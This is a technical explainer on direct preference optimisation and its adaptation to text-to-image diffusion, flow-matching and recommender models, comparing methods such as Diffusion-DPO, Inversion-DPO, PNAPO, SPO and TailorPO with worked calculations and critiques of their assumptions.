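# Direct preference optimisation for image diffusion models and recommender systems

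## Background: learning from comparisons without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a generative model on comparisons. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of two outputs for the same prompt, one of which a judge preferred (the winner) to the other (the loser). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) introduced the method for language models, to reach the same goal as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in fewer steps. RLHF first trains a reward model, a separate network that scores outputs as people would. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. DPO skips the reward model and the reinforcement learning, and fits the language model to the pairs with a single loss function.

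Researchers have since adapted DPO to image generators and recommender systems. The work on images is still young. In the updated version of their survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024) report that, as of January 2026, 93.5% of alignment studies on language models or diffusion models concerned language models. Most of the difficulty in adapting DPO comes from the ways image generators and recommenders differ from chatbots.

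### Diffusion models and recommenders

A text-to-image diffusion model turns a caption into a picture by removing noise from a random starting point. It learns to do so from pictures that the training procedure has deliberately spoiled. The procedure takes a clean picture x₀, draws Gaussian noise ε (an independent random value for every number in the picture) and mixes the two:

xₜ = αₜx₀ + σₜε

The index t is the noise level. At low levels the picture is slightly grainy, and at the highest nothing recognisable remains. The network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and outputs an estimate of the noise ε. The denoising error is the squared difference between this estimate and the true noise, and training minimises its average.

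Generation reverses this process. The sampler starts from pure noise, subtracts part of the noise that the network estimates, usually adds a little fresh randomness, and repeats this at the next lower noise level. Early steps settle the layout, and later steps fill in detail. The sampler needs many steps because a heavily noised picture is compatible with many clean ones. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a perfect network can only predict the average of these clean pictures, which is a blur. The early standard design, the denoising diffusion probabilistic model of Ho and colleagues (2020), typically needs 1,000 steps. Latent diffusion models reduce the computation by running the whole process on a compressed version of the picture.

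Flow matching is a newer variant in which the network predicts a velocity instead of the noise. The velocity is the direction and speed at which a noisy picture should move at a given moment so that random noise ends up distributed like real pictures. Lai and colleagues treat noise and velocity prediction as closely related descriptions of the same process of turning noise into data. In flow matching, the denoising error becomes the squared error in the predicted velocity.

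Classifier-free guidance strengthens the caption's influence during generation. At each step, the network makes one prediction with the caption and one with a blank in its place, and the sampler extrapolates from the blank prediction past the captioned one. A larger guidance weight makes pictures follow the caption more closely and usually reduces their variety.

A recommender takes a user's history and returns a ranked list of items, such as films, songs or products. Most recommenders score each candidate item given the history, sort the candidates and show the top few, perhaps ten from a catalogue that may hold millions. A sequential recommender treats the history as an ordered series and scores items by how likely each is to come next. Some recent systems use a language model, which takes the history as text and generates the title of the next item. DPO transfers most directly to these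 systems because they are already language models. The evidence about what users like is mostly implicit feedback, such as clicks, purchases and viewing time, which platforms treat as signs of preference without asking users for their opinions.

### From choices to scores

DPO starts from a model of choice that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives every output x for a prompt c a hidden score r(c, x), and the probability that a judge prefers output w to output l depends only on the gap between their scores:

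P(w beats l) = σ(r(c, w) − r(c, l)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ)

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Adding 5 to both scores leaves the probability unchanged, and this property makes DPO possible. No assignment of scores can reproduce cyclic preferences, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

RLHF fits a reward model by minimising −log σ(r(c, w) − r(c, l)) over the pairs. Lai and colleagues show that this matches predicted win rates to observed ones. For example, if seven in ten raters prefer w, the best-fitting reward gap is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

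With the scores in hand, RLHF adjusts the policy model, meaning the model in training, to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The reference model is a copy of the starting model, usually frozen. In language work, the starting model has typically been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on good examples alone. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(policy probability / reference probability) over the policy's outputs. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy favours outputs that the reference would rarely produce. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards outputs that score well only because of errors in the reward model.

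This reinforcement learning stage makes RLHF demanding in compute and memory. Every update needs new outputs from the current policy, and the hardware has to hold the policy, the reference model, the reward model and sometimes a fourth network that estimates future reward.

### The derivation of DPO

The objective above has an exact solution. Write π for the policy and π_ref for the reference. For each prompt, the best possible policy is

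π_opt(x | c) = π_ref(x | c) × exp(r(c, x)/β) / Z(c)

The optimal policy π_opt is the reference distribution with each probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divided by Z(c) so that the results sum to one. This policy is optimal because, for a given prompt, the objective equals β log Z(c) − β KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π_opt.

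The formula also shows how β affects the optimal policy. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equal probability and one has a reward one point higher. The optimal policy is then 2.7 times as likely to give the better answer as the other when β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β = 0.1. A small β therefore increases reward but reduces variety, and Lai and colleagues warn that it also makes training less stable and more prone to exploiting flaws in the reward.

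Nobody can use the solution as it stands, because Z(c) is a sum over every possible output, and for text that means every possible string. DPO gets around this by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(c, x) = β log(π_opt(x | c) / π_ref(x | c)) + β log Z(c)

So a reward determines an optimal policy, and a policy determines the reward for which it would be optimal, up to a constant for each prompt. If we replace π_opt with the policy being trained, β log(π/π_ref) becomes that policy's implicit reward, a score computed directly from the model's own probabilities. This is why the DPO paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

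The term with Z(c) is still impossible to compute, but it no longer matters. Winner and loser belong to the same prompt, so β log Z(c) appears in both rewards, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference. (The step survives the move to images: *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) repeats it for diffusion models.) What remains is the margin, the implicit reward of the winner minus that of the loser:

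margin = β × [log(π(w | c)/π_ref(w | c)) − log(π(l | c)/π_ref(l | c))]

loss = −log σ(margin)

Direct preference optimisation uses the standard logistic loss of a yes-or-no classifier. Training uses only the probabilities of two existing outputs under two models, so it doesn't require generating new outputs.

Suppose β = 0.1 and training has moved the winner's log ratio to +2 and the loser's to −1. The policy now gives the winner about 7.4 times the probability that the reference gives it, and the loser about 0.37 times. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, so the modelled probability that the winner beats the loser is σ(0.3) = 0.574, and the loss is −log 0.574 = 0.554. When training began, the policy and reference were identical, so the margin was 0, the modelled preference 0.5 and the loss 0.693. The loss has fallen only modestly for such a large shift in probabilities. To bring the modelled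 preference to 0.9, the winner's log ratio would have to exceed the loser's by about 22.

*Direct Preference Optimization* derives the gradient of the loss. Each update raises the log probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a weight of β × (1 − modelled preference). Pairs that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore have little effect on the update. In the worked pair, the weight has fallen to 85% of its starting value. If β were 0.5, the same log ratios would give a margin of 1.5 and a modelled preference of 0.818, and the weight would be 36% of its starting value. A larger β therefore makes the weight of each pair fall after a smaller move away from the reference. The loss needs no explicit KL penalty.

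In theory, DPO and RLHF share the same optimum. During training, RLHF keeps scoring new outputs as the policy changes, whereas basic DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs. Liu, Shao and colleagues rate the compute requirements of DPO for diffusion models as moderate and those of RLHF as high. They list sensitivity to distribution shift as one of DPO's weaknesses. The policy can move towards outputs unlike any in the pairs, for which the data provide no guidance.

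### What "reward-free" means

DPO is often called reward-free because its training loss contains no separate reward model. The term can be misleading, since it doesn't cover how the pairs were labelled.

In the plainest case there is no reward model anywhere. People compare outputs, and the loss takes their choices as they are.

A reward model can still label the pairs before training starts. In the DPO paper's sentiment test, for example, a classifier picks the winner of each pair. The loss is the one derived above, so the method still counts as reward-free, but any mistakes the classifier makes become part of the data. The same is true of pairs labelled by a large language model, which Liu, Shao and colleagues describe as a common way to save on human annotation, at the risk of inheriting the labelling model's biases. A method can also avoid reinforcement learning without avoiding a reward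 model. RRHF (Rank Responses to align Human Feedback), a method for text from about the same time as DPO, does not use reinforcement learning, but Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that it still relies on a reward model to rank the candidate answers.

A method is not reward-free if it uses a reward model at each training step. In denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), for example, an image model generates pictures, a reward function scores them, and the update makes the denoising steps that led to high scores more probable. ReFL passes the gradient of the reward model directly into the image model. Preference Ranking Optimization, a method for text, is not reward-free either. Human annotators supply its rankings and it uses no reinforcement learning, but its loss scales the contrast between two answers by the difference between their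 reward-model scores.

### Three assumptions that hold for text

The derivation assumes that the probability of an output can be computed. This is easy for a language model, which assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it, so the probability of the whole answer is the product. A diffusion model doesn't give this probability directly, because the same picture can arise along countless denoising paths and its probability is the total over all of them. Solving a differential equation can give the probability, but Lai and colleagues describe this as computationally intensive, and add that differentiating through a whole path can make gradients vanish or explode. Diffusion-DPO, the adaptation that the developers of Stable Diffusion 3 applied to their large base models, therefore uses denoising errors. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026)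 interprets the difference between the policy's error and the reference's, with the sign reversed, as the implicit reward. Probabilities are easier to compute for recommenders, since scores over a finite catalogue can be converted into them.

DPO also assumes that someone compared the two outputs. For chatbots, an annotator reads both answers and picks one. In a recommender system, a user who clicks on a film has not rejected the thousands of others in the catalogue, most of which were never shown to them. Image raters do compare two outputs, but they judge finished images, whereas a diffusion model is trained at individual noise levels, for which no one has given preferences.

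The remaining assumption is that comparing two outputs is enough. This is useful for a chatbot, which usually shows one answer, but a recommender has to rank the right item above many others, and an item can win most pairwise comparisons without being likely to come first. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. It assumes that a judge picks the best of K items with probability proportional to the exponential of each item's score, then picks the best of those left, and so on; with K = 2 it reduces to Bradley–Terry. Suppose an item faces 99 rivals with equal scores and would beat any one of them with probability 0.9. Under this model, its chance of coming first among all hundred is 9/(9 + 99), or about 8%. This is why S-DPO, a version of DPO for recommenders, compares each winner with several losers at once.

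## How denoising error stands in for the probability of an image

Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the probability of an image in the DPO loss with the denoising error. Some steps from probability to error are exact and others are approximations, which several later methods try to correct.

### Why the probability of a picture is out of reach

A sampler with T steps passes through a series of pictures, from pure noise x_T down to the finished picture x₀. The probability of the whole series, or path, is easy to compute. Each denoising step is a draw from a Gaussian distribution. The network supplies the mean and the noise schedule fixes the variance, so a standard formula gives the probability of moving from xₜ to xₜ₋₁. (Strictly, these are probability densities, because pictures are continuous.) The probability of the path is a product:

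π(path | c) = p(x_T) × product over t of π(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c)

The probability of the finished picture is harder to compute, because many paths lead to it. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear-DPO*, write it as an integral of the path probability over every possible value of x₁ to x_T. If the compressed picture consists of 16,384 numbers and the sampler takes 1,000 steps, the integral runs over about 16 million variables. Estimating the integral by running the sampler many times would not work either, because practically every run ends in a different picture.

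Language models avoid this integral because every token they generate stays in the answer, so the finished text records the whole path, whereas a diffusion model discards its intermediate images.

### Scoring the path instead of the picture

Diffusion-DPO first changes what the reward applies to. It assigns a reward to a whole path, and the reward of a picture becomes the average over the paths that could have produced it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Inversion-DPO*, set out the matching objective, which is the expected path reward minus β times the KL divergence between the policy's paths and the reference's paths. The derivation of DPO then goes through as it did for text, and Z(c) cancels again. In the survey by Liu, Shao and colleagues, the loss for one pair becomes

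loss = −log σ(β × average over paths of [log π(path to w)/π_ref(path to w) − log π(path to l)/π_ref(path to l)])

Penalising divergence between denoising paths holds the policy more tightly to the reference than the original objective does, which penalises only divergence between finished images. Two models can produce the same images by different paths, and the path penalty includes that difference, so the divergence between paths is never smaller than the divergence between finished images.

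Taking logarithms turns the product over steps into a sum. Both models start from the same distribution of pure noise, so, as Lai and colleagues show, that factor cancels and only the steps remain:

log π(path)/π_ref(path) = sum over t of log [π(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c)/π_ref(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c)]

With 1,000 steps, two pictures and two models, computing this sum takes 4,000 network evaluations for a single preference pair. Computing the gradient would also require keeping the policy's intermediate results in memory.

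Jensen's inequality removes most of this work. For a convex function, which curves upwards, the function of an average is never larger than the average of the function. The loss −log σ(u) is convex in u. A sum of T terms equals T times the average term, so the average over noise levels can move outside:

−log σ(average of u) ≤ average of −log σ(u)

Here u is the difference between the log ratios at one step, winner's minus loser's, multiplied by βT. Training can now draw a single random noise level for each pair and average over noise levels across many updates. It minimises an upper bound on the path loss.

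The bound can be loose. Suppose u is 3 at half of the noise levels and −1 at the other half. The average is 1, so the path loss is 0.313, but the bound averages the losses at the two values, 0.049 and 1.313, which gives 0.681. The bound can therefore be high for a policy that favours the winner's path overall if u is negative at some noise levels. In effect, the bound applies the judgement on the finished picture to every noise level separately.

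### Replacing the model's path with added noise

The remaining obstacle is that the average is over paths the model could have taken to a given picture, and sampling such a path from its endpoint is intractable. Diffusion-DPO instead uses the noising procedure from ordinary training, adding noise to the finished picture and treating the result as a point on the path.

The premise is that adding noise and removing it trace the same paths in opposite directions. For a perfectly trained model this is true. For a real one, a standard identity shows what the substitution leaves out. The log probability of a picture equals a quantity called the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which can be estimated from noised pictures, plus a path gap. The path gap is the KL divergence from the noised paths to the paths that the model would really have taken to that picture. Subtracting the reference's version from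 the policy's gives

log π(w | c)/π_ref(w | c) = (policy's ELBO − reference's ELBO) + (policy's path gap − reference's path gap)

Diffusion-DPO keeps the first bracket and drops the second. At the start of training the two models are identical, so the second bracket is zero and dropping it introduces no error. As the policy changes, the second bracket can become large, whether positive or negative, and no term in the loss keeps it small. Dropping it also weakens the guarantee from Jensen's inequality, because the bound now applies to an approximation of the path loss and may lie below the path loss itself.

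The rest is algebra. Once the clean picture and its noisy version xₜ are both known, the slightly cleaner picture xₜ₋₁ has a Gaussian distribution with a known mean. This distribution can be called the true step. Averaging a log ratio over the true step gives a difference of two KL divergences:

average log ratio = −[KL(true step ‖ policy's step) − KL(true step ‖ reference's step)]

The log ratio is positive when the policy's denoising step is closer to the true step than the reference model's is. The loss in the survey has four divergences, two for the winning image and two for the losing one.

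Li, Xu and colleagues assume that all of these Gaussians have the same variance at a given noise level. The KL divergence between two Gaussians of equal variance is the squared distance between their means, divided by twice the variance. The means differ only because the network estimates the noise ε, while the true step uses its exact value. Each divergence therefore reduces to the denoising error multiplied by a factor λₜ that depends only on the noise level. Li, Xu and colleagues note that λₜ is a constant in practice, so the trained loss also weights the noise levels differently from the derived one.

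### The loss in words and numbers

Write e for the policy's denoising error on a noisy picture and e_ref for the reference's error on the same picture. The Diffusion-DPO loss is

loss = −log σ(−B × {[e(w) − e_ref(w)] − [e(l) − e_ref(l)]})

where B = βTλ. The first square bracket is negative if the policy denoises the winner better than the reference does, and the second is negative if it denoises the loser better. The loss falls when the policy improves more on the winner than on the loser. At a given noise level, −B × (e − e_ref) plays the part of a picture's implicit reward.

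Suppose B is 2,500, a value that Li, Xu and colleagues give as an example. At some noise level the policy's error on the winner is 0.1000, against 0.1002 for the reference. On the loser the policy's error is 0.1201, against 0.1200 for the reference. The calculation runs as follows:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Winner: policy error minus reference error | −0.0002 |
| Loser: policy error minus reference error | +0.0001 |
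| Difference between the two | −0.0003 |
| Logit: −2,500 × −0.0003 | 0.75 |
| Modelled preference: σ(0.75) | 0.679 |
| Loss: −log 0.679 | 0.387 |

A change in the fourth decimal place of the error has moved the modelled preference from 0.5 to 0.679. Without the large constant, the same change would move it to about 0.5001.

Li, Xu and colleagues consider a β of 2,500 far larger than the values usual in language work, and say that existing methods need learning rates as small as 10⁻⁸ to keep training stable. Part of the difference in β comes from the units. The errors in the example are averages over all the numbers in a picture, whereas the log probability of a text answer is a total over its tokens. For a compressed picture of 16,384 numbers, an average difference of 0.0003 is a total difference of about 4.9, and a β of 2,500 applied to the average is equivalent to about 0.15 applied to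 the total.

For each update, the training program draws a preference pair and a random noise level, adds noise to both images, and runs the policy and the reference on each. This takes four network evaluations, of which only the policy's two need gradients. In the version that Lai and colleagues describe, the winner and the loser receive the same noise. Some noise draws are harder to remove than others, and sharing the draw cancels part of this variation when the errors are subtracted. Otherwise the variation could hide the preference, since the differences in error can be as small as 0.0003.

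Li, Xu and colleagues derive a gradient that combines two updates. One lowers the denoising error on the winner, as supervised fine-tuning would, and the other raises the error on the loser. Both updates are scaled by the same weight as in DPO for text, with B in place of β. In the example, this weight has fallen from 1,250 at the start of training to about 800.

### Paths from the model itself

Yang and colleagues kept the model's own denoising paths in D3PO, which they introduced in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (2024). (A later method for discrete diffusion models, which generate symbols instead of continuous values, is also called D3PO.) Liu, Shao and colleagues describe the objective of Yang's D3PO as similar to Diffusion-DPO's, differing mainly in where the noisy images come from.

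A path saved while the sampler runs is the path that produced the finished picture. D3PO therefore doesn't need the premise about forward noise and can compute the probability of each step from the Gaussian formula. But the model has to generate the pictures step by step, which takes dozens of network evaluations per picture, whereas forward noising takes one line of arithmetic. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs*, attribute D3PO's inefficiency to this repeated denoising. Existing collections of preference pairs are also of limited use to D3PO because they usually contain only finished pictures. Saved paths gradually go out of date as the model is updated.

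Inversion-DPO tries to recover the sequence of noisy versions that links a finished picture to its starting noise when that sequence was not recorded. It relies on denoising diffusion implicit models (DDIM), a sampling method that can run without adding new randomness, so that each starting noise leads to exactly one picture. Inversion runs this sampler backwards. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the current picture, and the procedure uses the estimate to move up one noise level instead of down. This works if the estimate barely changes between neighbouring levels, which is closer to being true when the steps are small. Li, Liu and colleagues tried 20, 40 and 80 inversion steps and got better results with more steps.

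Inversion-DPO argues that forward noising introduces large estimation errors. The full method also differs from Diffusion-DPO by training on the whole path instead of one random noise level, so the paper isolates the effect of the errors with a test in which Inversion-DPO uses a single random level too. PickScore, a learned measure of human preference, rose from 0.227 to 0.228 on SDXL, the larger of the two models, and did not change on Stable Diffusion 1.5. If the errors from forward noising are large, correcting them made surprisingly little difference.

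The loss in Inversion-DPO has two terms instead of four:

loss = −log σ(β × sum over t of {‖ε_π(wₜ) − ε_ref(wₜ)‖² − ‖ε_π(lₜ) − ε_ref(lₜ)‖²})

Here ε_π and ε_ref are the noise estimates of the policy and the reference, and wₜ and lₜ are points on the recovered paths. The true noise drops out of the loss because the derivation assumes that the policy would retrace the recovered path almost exactly. The remaining terms measure only how much the two models' estimates differ. The loss falls when the estimates differ more on the winner's path than on the loser's, regardless of the direction in which the policy has moved.

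If the policy starts training as an exact copy of the reference, both squared differences and their gradients are zero, so the printed formula gives no direction for the first update. The reported runs still improved the models, so the implementation presumably differs from the formula in some detail. The paper's derivation also takes the path from the policy, while its diagram of the procedure takes it from the reference.

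### Flow matching and the missing step probabilities

Diffusion-DPO compares the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to the same denoising step. This normally doesn't work for flow-matching models, because their path is deterministic. Given xₜ, the velocity fixes the next picture exactly, so that picture has all the probability and every other picture has none. If the two models predict even slightly different velocities, the ratio of their probabilities is meaningless.

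*Linear-DPO*, from May 2026, gets around this by rewriting the path as a stochastic differential equation, which adds a little random noise at every moment. The noise alone would spread the pictures out too much, so the equation also includes a push towards more probable pictures. Individual paths change, but the overall distribution of pictures at each noise level stays the same.

The push depends on the score, which is the direction in which a small change to the noisy picture raises its log probability fastest. In rectified flow, the form of flow matching used in Stable Diffusion 3, the velocity network already provides it. Rectified flow mixes picture and noise along a straight line:

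xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε, with velocity v = ε − x₀

Rearranging gives ε = xₜ + (1 − t)v, so an estimate of the velocity v also gives an estimate of the noise ε. The score is minus the estimated noise divided by t. The new equation therefore needs no second network.

Cutting the equation into short steps makes each step a Gaussian again. The policy and the reference share a variance g², where g is the strength of the added noise, and their means differ only through the predicted velocities. The KL divergences become squared velocity errors multiplied by

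λₜ = (1/2g²) × (1 + g²(1 − t)/2t)²

As g shrinks towards zero, λₜ grows without limit, so the original problem with deterministic paths returns in another form. In practice the choice of g makes no difference, because Li, Xu and colleagues treat λₜ as a constant too. The result is the Diffusion-DPO loss with velocity errors in place of noise errors.

Replacing the noise error with the velocity error affects training. In rectified flow, the squared velocity error equals the squared noise error divided by (1 − t)², so it is 4 times as large at t = 0.5 and 100 times as large at t = 0.9. If the loss is multiplied by the same constant at every noise level, a loss on velocities therefore gives more weight to the noisier levels than a loss on noise does.

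Li, Xu and colleagues are wrong to claim that earlier studies of preference optimisation for images dealt only with diffusion models and did not discuss flow matching. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* introduced Flow-DPO, a version of DPO for flow-matching video models, in January 2025, sixteen months before *Linear-DPO*. The claim is wrong even if restricted to still images, because the developers of Stable Diffusion 3 had already applied Diffusion-DPO to their base models. Lu and colleagues also compare their method with CaPO, an earlier preference method that had been used on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

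Lu and colleagues add that existing methods for rectified flow typically just replace noise prediction with velocity prediction. *Linear-DPO* weights pairs differently but otherwise arrives at the same replacement. Its contribution here is a derivation that covers noise, score and velocity prediction together and justifies the replacement.

### Keeping the starting noise

Rectified flow also allows a less compute-intensive fix for the forward-noise premise. Suppose a model turns one noise sample, A, into a picture of a cat. Diffusion-DPO would later mix that picture with an unrelated noise sample, B, and treat the halfway point as part of the model's path to the cat. But the model would have turned B into a different picture, so its path to the cat doesn't pass through that point.

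Lu and colleagues' method, Prior Noise-Aware Preference Optimization (PNAPO), avoids the mismatch by saving the starting noise of the winner and the loser when they are generated, alongside the usual prompt and two pictures. The paths of rectified flow are nearly straight, so a point on the line between the saved noise and the finished picture closely approximates a point on the real path. Like D3PO, PNAPO gets close to the model's own path, but it has to save only one noise sample per picture and never reruns the sampler during training. Its loss is the velocity version of Diffusion-DPO with the saved noise in place of a random draw.

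The paper argues that this reduces the approximation error. The KL divergence between assumed and real paths splits into a part for the starting noise and a part for everything between the noise and the picture. Saving the noise removes the first part, so Lu and colleagues conclude that the total error cannot be larger than in Diffusion-DPO. That conclusion also requires the second part to be no larger for saved noise than for random noise, which is not guaranteed because the two methods average it over different starting points. Nearly straight paths make it plausible.

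PNAPO can't use ordinary preference datasets because they discard the noise. Lu and colleagues instead generated new data with the model they intended to fine-tune, so that the saved noise belonged to that model's paths. They used 20,000 prompts, with two pictures per prompt and 50 sampling steps per picture, and then used a reward model, HPSv2.1, to choose the winner of each pair.

PNAPO also uses the reward model in its training loss, so the full method is not strictly reward-free. It multiplies β by 2σ(δ) − 1, where δ is the gap between the two reward scores. The multiplier is 0.46 for a gap of 1 and 0.91 for a gap of 3, so β is smaller for pairs with similar scores. A second multiplier halves β between training steps 1,000 and 2,000, because Lu and colleagues found that a fixed β increasingly pulled the policy back towards the reference.

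These adjustments make it harder to tell how much the saved noise contributes. When Lu and colleagues added only the saved noise to Diffusion-DPO, all five automatic scores rose slightly, by roughly a quarter to a half of the full method's gain. This is better evidence against using independent noise than the single-level test of Inversion-DPO, but it comes from a different kind of model, and the method relies on straight paths that ordinary diffusion models don't have.

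### Score matching as the training objective

Zhu, Xiao and Honavar introduced Direct Score Preference Optimization (DSPO) in 2025. According to Li, Xu and colleagues, adapting DPO directly to diffusion models causes estimation errors, and DSPO instead uses a score-matching objective to stay consistent with pretraining.

Score matching trains a network to predict the score of a noisy picture. For a diffusion model, the score is minus the expected noise divided by the noise strength σₜ, so a network that predicts noise has already learned the score, up to a known factor. Fine-tuning by score matching therefore continues the same kind of regression as pretraining. Diffusion-DPO instead places its squared errors inside a logistic loss for choosing between two options, and half of its gradient increases an error that pretraining had reduced.

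## Assigning an image preference to single denoising steps

Diffusion-DPO takes one human choice between two finished pictures and applies it at every noise level. This assumes that the picture people prefer at the end is also the better one at every earlier step. In their survey, Liu, Shao and colleagues name this assumption of constant preference as a key limitation of the method.

The assumption that a preference for an image applies to every denoising step is doubtful because the noisy early steps settle the layout and the later ones fill in detail. A rater who picks an image for its layout may not have liked its texture.

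### A better layout with worse detail

*Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (Liang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two pictures for the prompt "A cat jumps on a dog". The preferred picture has the better arrangement of the two animals, but the cat's leg merges into the dog's body, while the rejected picture has cleaner detail.

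Suppose a rater's score is the sum of a layout score and a detail score, and the winner is 2 points ahead on layout and 1 point behind on detail. The winner leads by 1 point overall, so the Bradley–Terry model gives it a 0.73 chance of being chosen. At a high noise level, both pictures are little more than coloured blobs, and an update there teaches the policy the better layout. At a low noise level, the layout is already visible in the noisy picture, so the denoising error depends mostly on details such as edges and fur. A rater judging only detail would choose the winner with probability σ(−1), or 0.27. But the update still lowers the error on the winner's merged leg and raises it on the loser's cleaner outlines, so the policy learns worse detail.

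It is hard to say how common such pairs are. Liang and colleagues give hand-picked examples but no count, because labelling a test set for detail alone would be difficult. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) tries to count them by running automatic scorers on Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of human choices between generated pictures. Nearly half of the winners had a lower aesthetic score than the loser, about 40% had a lower CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its caption, and over 70% scored lower on at least one of the two. But if both scores were random, the winner would score lower on at least one in 75% of pairs, so these figures can't separate real trade-offs from scorer errors.

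Training can also tolerate some wrong labels, because it averages over many pairs. If the aesthetic scores are a fair guide, the winner looks better in slightly more than half of pairs. The signal about detail would then be weak but correct on average.

### SPO: comparing candidates from a shared start

Liang and colleagues' Step-by-step Preference Optimization (SPO) makes a new comparison at each denoising step. It starts from one noisy picture and takes the next step four times, with different random noise each time. A separate network scores the four candidates, and the best and worst become the winner and loser for that step. The policy then trains on this pair with the DPO loss, using the Gaussian formula for the probability of each step. SPO continues from a randomly chosen candidate. When Liang and colleagues always continued from the best candidate, or always from the worst, the model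 scored lower than it had before training.

Because the candidates come from the same noisy picture, they have nearly the same layout and differ mainly in detail. On SDXL the differences after one step were too small to judge, so Liang and colleagues ran each candidate for four steps before scoring it. They acknowledge that SPO does little to make pictures follow their captions. They also say it does not work with flow-matching models, whose steps contain no randomness. A stochastic version of flow matching, such as the one in *Linear-DPO*, could in principle supply that randomness.

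SPO judges the steps with a modified PickScore model that also receives the noise level. Liang and colleagues trained this model on Pick-a-Pic by adding equal noise to both pictures in a pair and keeping the human label. SPO therefore still assumes that the preference is constant across noise levels, but it uses this assumption to train the scorer instead of the policy.

The assumption probably does less harm when training the scorer. The scorer takes the whole noisy picture as input, and at a low noise level the cat picture with the better arrangement is still better overall. From many pairs, the scorer can learn that good layout and clean detail each make a picture better. When it later compares two candidates with the same layout, it ranks them by detail alone. Diffusion-DPO doesn't separate layout from detail in this way, because each update pushes the policy towards whatever the winner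 contains at that noise level.

The scorer has trouble at high noise levels when the winning image has better detail but a worse layout. Noise hides the detail that made the image win and leaves the worse layout visible. Liang and colleagues leave out the steps above 750 on a scale of 1,000 because such noisy images are difficult to compare. When they included these steps, the model again scored lower after training than before.

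### TailorPO: two objections and a different judge

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking*, object to how D3PO uses the label on a finished picture. They define the quality of a noisy picture as the average reward of all the finished pictures that could come from it. One finished picture is only a single sample of these, so it can give the wrong preference order. Suppose the finished pictures from noisy picture A average 6 points and those from B average 5, each with a standard deviation of 1. B's finished picture will beat A's about 24% of the time. The objection applies only if the sampler is random. A deterministic sampler turns each noisy picture into one finished picture, so the noisy pictures always rank in the same order as the finished ones.

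Ren and colleagues also object to the direction of the gradient. D3PO compares two steps that start from different noisy pictures. Write μ for the policy's predicted mean of the next picture and x for the picture that the sampler actually drew. If a change in the network's weights affects both predictions in about the same way, the update moves them in the direction

(x_w − μ_w) − (x_l − μ_l) = (x_w − x_l) + (μ_l − μ_w)

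The term x_w − x_l points from the loser to the winner, as it should, but μ_l − μ_w points back towards the loser. For example, if each picture is a single number, with predictions of 5 for the winner and 3 for the loser and actual draws of 5.2 and 3.4, the direction is (5.2 − 3.4) + (3 − 5) = −0.2. The update therefore moves the prediction down, towards the loser.

This objection seems overstated. The differences x − μ are only the random noise that the sampler added, 0.2 for the winner and 0.4 for the loser. The term μ_l − μ_w removes the part of the gap that existed before the step. A better argument for a shared start is that two candidates from the same noisy picture differ only in the added noise, so a preference for one is a preference for its noise. With different starts, the preference may have nothing to do with the step that the update changes.

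Ren and colleagues' method, Tailored Preference Optimization (TailorPO), samples two candidates from the same noisy image. The diffusion model estimates the clean image for each candidate, and an existing reward model for clean images scores the estimates to rank the candidates. TailorPO then continues from the better one. Continuing from the better candidate had damaged the model in SPO, although the two set-ups differ in several ways, including the number of candidates.

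TailorPO needs no new scorer, but the estimated clean picture is a blurred average of many possible ones, and its reward is not the same as their average reward. Ren and colleagues measured the difference by completing each noisy picture 100 times. They used 20 sampling steps, counting down to the finished picture. Before fine-tuning, the estimated aesthetic score was off by 0.5% on average at step 1 and by 5.5% at step 12. For a reward based on how well a picture compresses as a JPEG, the error at step 12 was 23%. They didn't check steps 16 and 20, where the estimates are blurriest, although TailorPO trains on both.

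Ren and colleagues reply that small errors in the estimated rewards are harmless because training uses only the order of the two candidates. This is true if the errors are similar for both candidates or smaller than the gap between their rewards, but that gap can be very small when the candidates share a starting point. A variant called TailorPO-G widens the gap by using the reward model's gradient to push the winner towards a higher reward before the update.

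The experiments support the shared start more than the new ranking. Step-level ranking without a shared start scored no better than D3PO on the aesthetic measure, though the two were tested in separate runs. Adding the shared start clearly improved results.

### Scorers that read noisy pictures directly

A diffusion model can already process pictures at every noise level, so it can also score them. The latent reward model in *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* reuses parts of a diffusion model to score compressed noisy pictures, without first estimating and decompressing a clean version. The matching training method, Latent Preference Optimization (LPO), resembles SPO. It scores four candidates from a shared starting point and trains on the best and worst if their scores differ enough.

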